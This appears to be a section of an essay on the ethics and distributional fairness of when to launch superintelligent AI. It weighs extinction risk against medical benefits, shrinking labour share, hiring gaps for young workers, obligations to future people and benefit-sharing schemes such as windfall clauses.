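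The "fair innings" argument from medical ethics holds that everyone deserves a chance at a normal lifespan before others get more. This is compatible with believing that the years after seventy are valuable. The argument supports faster AI progress for the sake of a forty-year-old with incurable cancer, but caution for the sake of a healthy child, who will probably live a normal lifespan unless someone launches a dangerous AI.

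### Would the benefits reach the poor?

The case for speed on behalf of the poor assumes that they would receive the new medicine. Suppose someone with 40 years left would gain 20 more from it. She could accept a risk of catastrophe of up to 33% without lowering her life expectancy if she were sure to get the treatment, but only about 5% if she had a one-in-ten chance of getting it. Uncertainty about access would matter much less if the treatment added 1,400 years.

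HIV treatment shows how large the gap can be. Effective combinations of drugs became standard in rich countries in 1996. At the end of 2003, about 400,000 of the roughly six million people in poorer countries who needed these drugs were taking them. Competition from generic manufacturers cut the price from more than $10,000 a year to a few hundred dollars. More than 30 million people around the world now receive treatment, but millions died before it reached them.

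A superintelligence might shorten the delay before some people get new medicines by making drugs very cheap to invent and produce, but it would not by itself build clinics in villages or make patent holders lower their prices. People who would otherwise get a medicine seven years after its launch would get it on the same date if it launched seven years later and reached them immediately, and safety researchers would have had seven more years to work.

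### How the gains are shared so far

Bostrom leaves profits and national advantage out of his paper. They matter less than medicine if AI can give everyone centuries of life, but much more if AI mainly makes the economy richer.

Much of the worry is about the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as pay rather than to owners as profit. In the United States it stayed between about 60% and 65% from the Second World War until early this century, but by the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to a record low of 52.8%, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). Another measure, employees' pay and benefits divided by gross domestic income, was 49.6% in the third quarter (Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP*). The two measures use different definitions, so the gap between these figures does not show a three-point fall in one quarter.

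AI can't have caused most of this decline, which began in 2001. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, attributes part of it to measurement problems but sees a clear downward trend even without them. *US workers' share of GDP at an all-time low* (McGeever, 2026) reports that American productivity rose by more than 90% between 1980 and 2025 while hourly pay rose by only 33%. McGeever blames weaker bargaining power, technology and globalisation. The economist Gregory Daco says in *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) that the productivity gains behind today's record profit margins largely predate the AI boom. He thinks AI has so far only concentrated the gains further.

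Who gains therefore depends heavily on who owns companies. The richest 1% of American households hold about a third of the country's wealth and the bottom half holds 2%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Fed’s Barr Urges Preparation For Possible ‘Serious Short-Term Disruptions’ In Labor Market*. If households shared AI's profits in proportion to their current wealth, the average household in the top 1% would get about 800 times as much as the average household in the bottom half.

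The gains could still spread. In The Tribune's *Fed Governor Barr warns AI market concentration could widen inequality*, Barr credits strong competition with keeping access to AI fairly broad so far. If that competition lasts, AI could become what he calls "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity". In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, a speech from July 2026, he raised the possibility that workers on low and middle incomes would benefit most. Daco points to the 1990s, when a few companies took the early profits from computing but cheaper software later raised productivity and wages elsewhere. He warns that AI may not follow the same timetable.

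Some of the money already goes abroad. Roytburg reports that America's net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual rate of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. A country can therefore profit from AI without a leading lab, but it needs advanced factories, which the poorest countries don't have.

#### Young workers

The clearest evidence of possible losses concerns people starting their careers. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll records to compare American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs where AI can do much of the work with workers of the same age in other jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment fell by about 11% in the first group and grew by about 10% in the second. Employment in the first group is therefore about 19%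 lower than if it had kept pace with the second. The gap comes mainly from reduced hiring of young people, not dismissals, and is concentrated in occupations where AI replaces human tasks instead of assisting with them. The paper finds no comparable gap among experienced workers and no widespread loss of jobs.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they first published their findings in 2025, Google economists blamed higher interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). The gap has kept growing since interest rates peaked, and it remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology companies. However, it shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends began before generative AI was widespread, and national surveys show smaller gaps. SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, notes that other researchers have found weaker hiring of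 young people in similar jobs in both the United States and Britain. AI has probably contributed to the gap, but nobody knows how much.

If AI has already made it harder for young people to find work, they are bearing more than their share of the harm, and they also have the most years to lose in a catastrophe. A twenty-three-year-old who can't find work could still end up far better off if AI later gave her centuries of healthy life, but she might not if it gave her only a few extra years and a lower income.

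### People who may never exist

Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. It is hard to say that preventing those births wrongs anyone, since a person who never exists has no life to lose. Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view and therefore gives them no weight.

That view can still count future people who will exist. If AI took control and kept later generations in misery, they would have grounds to complain. But the philosopher Derek Parfit showed in 1984 that our choices can also change who is born. Delaying a launch by a year would change when couples met and conceived children, so after a few generations almost entirely different people would be alive. Someone born into a bleak world after a reckless launch could not say that a careful launch would have given her a better life, because she would never have been born. Unless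 her life was worse than no life at all, the launch did not make her worse off. Most people would still think the developers had acted badly, which suggests that harm to particular people is not all that matters.

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom argued that if possible future people count in full, safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay would use up only a small part of the time available. Waiting 10 million years, for example, would use up 1% of a billion-year future. Bostrom therefore wrote that reducing existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

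We can combine this view with his later timing model. If the risk is 20% today and falls by 10% each year, the best wait is eight months when only people now alive count. If success would begin a billion-year future and nothing else threatens humanity in the meantime, the best wait is about 160 years, which is too long for anyone alive today to benefit. By then the risk would have fallen to around one in 100 million.

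The best wait depends heavily on the assumption that nothing else threatens humanity. Suppose that other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and that a superintelligence would end them. The best wait is then about 29 years, and the launch carries a risk of just under 1%. At the present death rate, about 1.8 billion people would die during that wait.

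Häggström objects to Bostrom publishing the case for existing people first and leaving future generations to later work, because humanity might not survive long enough for that work to appear if developers followed the first paper. The two papers don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions, but few people hold either view without qualification. Most would not let billions of living people die for the sake of hypothetical ones, but would also regret humanity's extinction for more than the years of life lost by the living.

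### Whether sharing the benefits would make the danger fair

Hansson and his colleague Hélène Hermansson suggest seven questions to ask about any risk. One is whether redistribution or compensation could make the distribution of risks and benefits less unfair (Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand, 2026, *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*).

Companies could share their profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", a promise by AI companies to give away part of any extremely large profits. If a company made $2 trillion a year in profit and divided half of it equally among eight billion people, each would get $125 a year. That is a lot for a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year but very little for most Americans.

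The payments could compensate the farmer for a small risk but not a large one. If she has 40 years left, a 1% risk of extinction shortens her life by 0.4 years on average. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, as Jones estimates for Americans, her loss is worth $2,400, and the payments would cover it in about 19 years. For a 10% risk, they would take 192 years. This method also assigns poorer people less compensation for the same risk, which is a good reason not to treat the payment as proof that the bargain is fair.

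Guaranteed access to medicine would do more for her. In the earlier example with 20 extra years, being certain of treatment raised a person's limit from about 5% to 33%. The promise would need to be binding before the launch, with money set aside for clinics and delivery, because a company or government that controlled a superintelligence might be too powerful for anyone to enforce the promise afterwards.

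International benefit-sharing could go further by giving poor countries the means to produce the benefits themselves. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand think countries that sell small nuclear reactors should gradually pass on the engineering knowledge, so that buyers don't remain dependent on them. Passing on the most capable AI models would be riskier, since criminals might copy them and more governments could join the race. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology in return. An AI agreement could similarly provide medicines, computing time and supervised use of models without giving away the models.

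These measures would move many people out of the group that faces only the danger, but they would not give anyone a say in the decision. Hermansson and Hansson also ask whether the people at risk take part in the decision, whether they have all the relevant information, and whether some of them can't be included at all. A child certain to get 20 extra years would still lose on average from any risk above about one in four. Larger benefits or a safer launch could help children, but only a safer launch would help people who would never be born if humanity went extinct.
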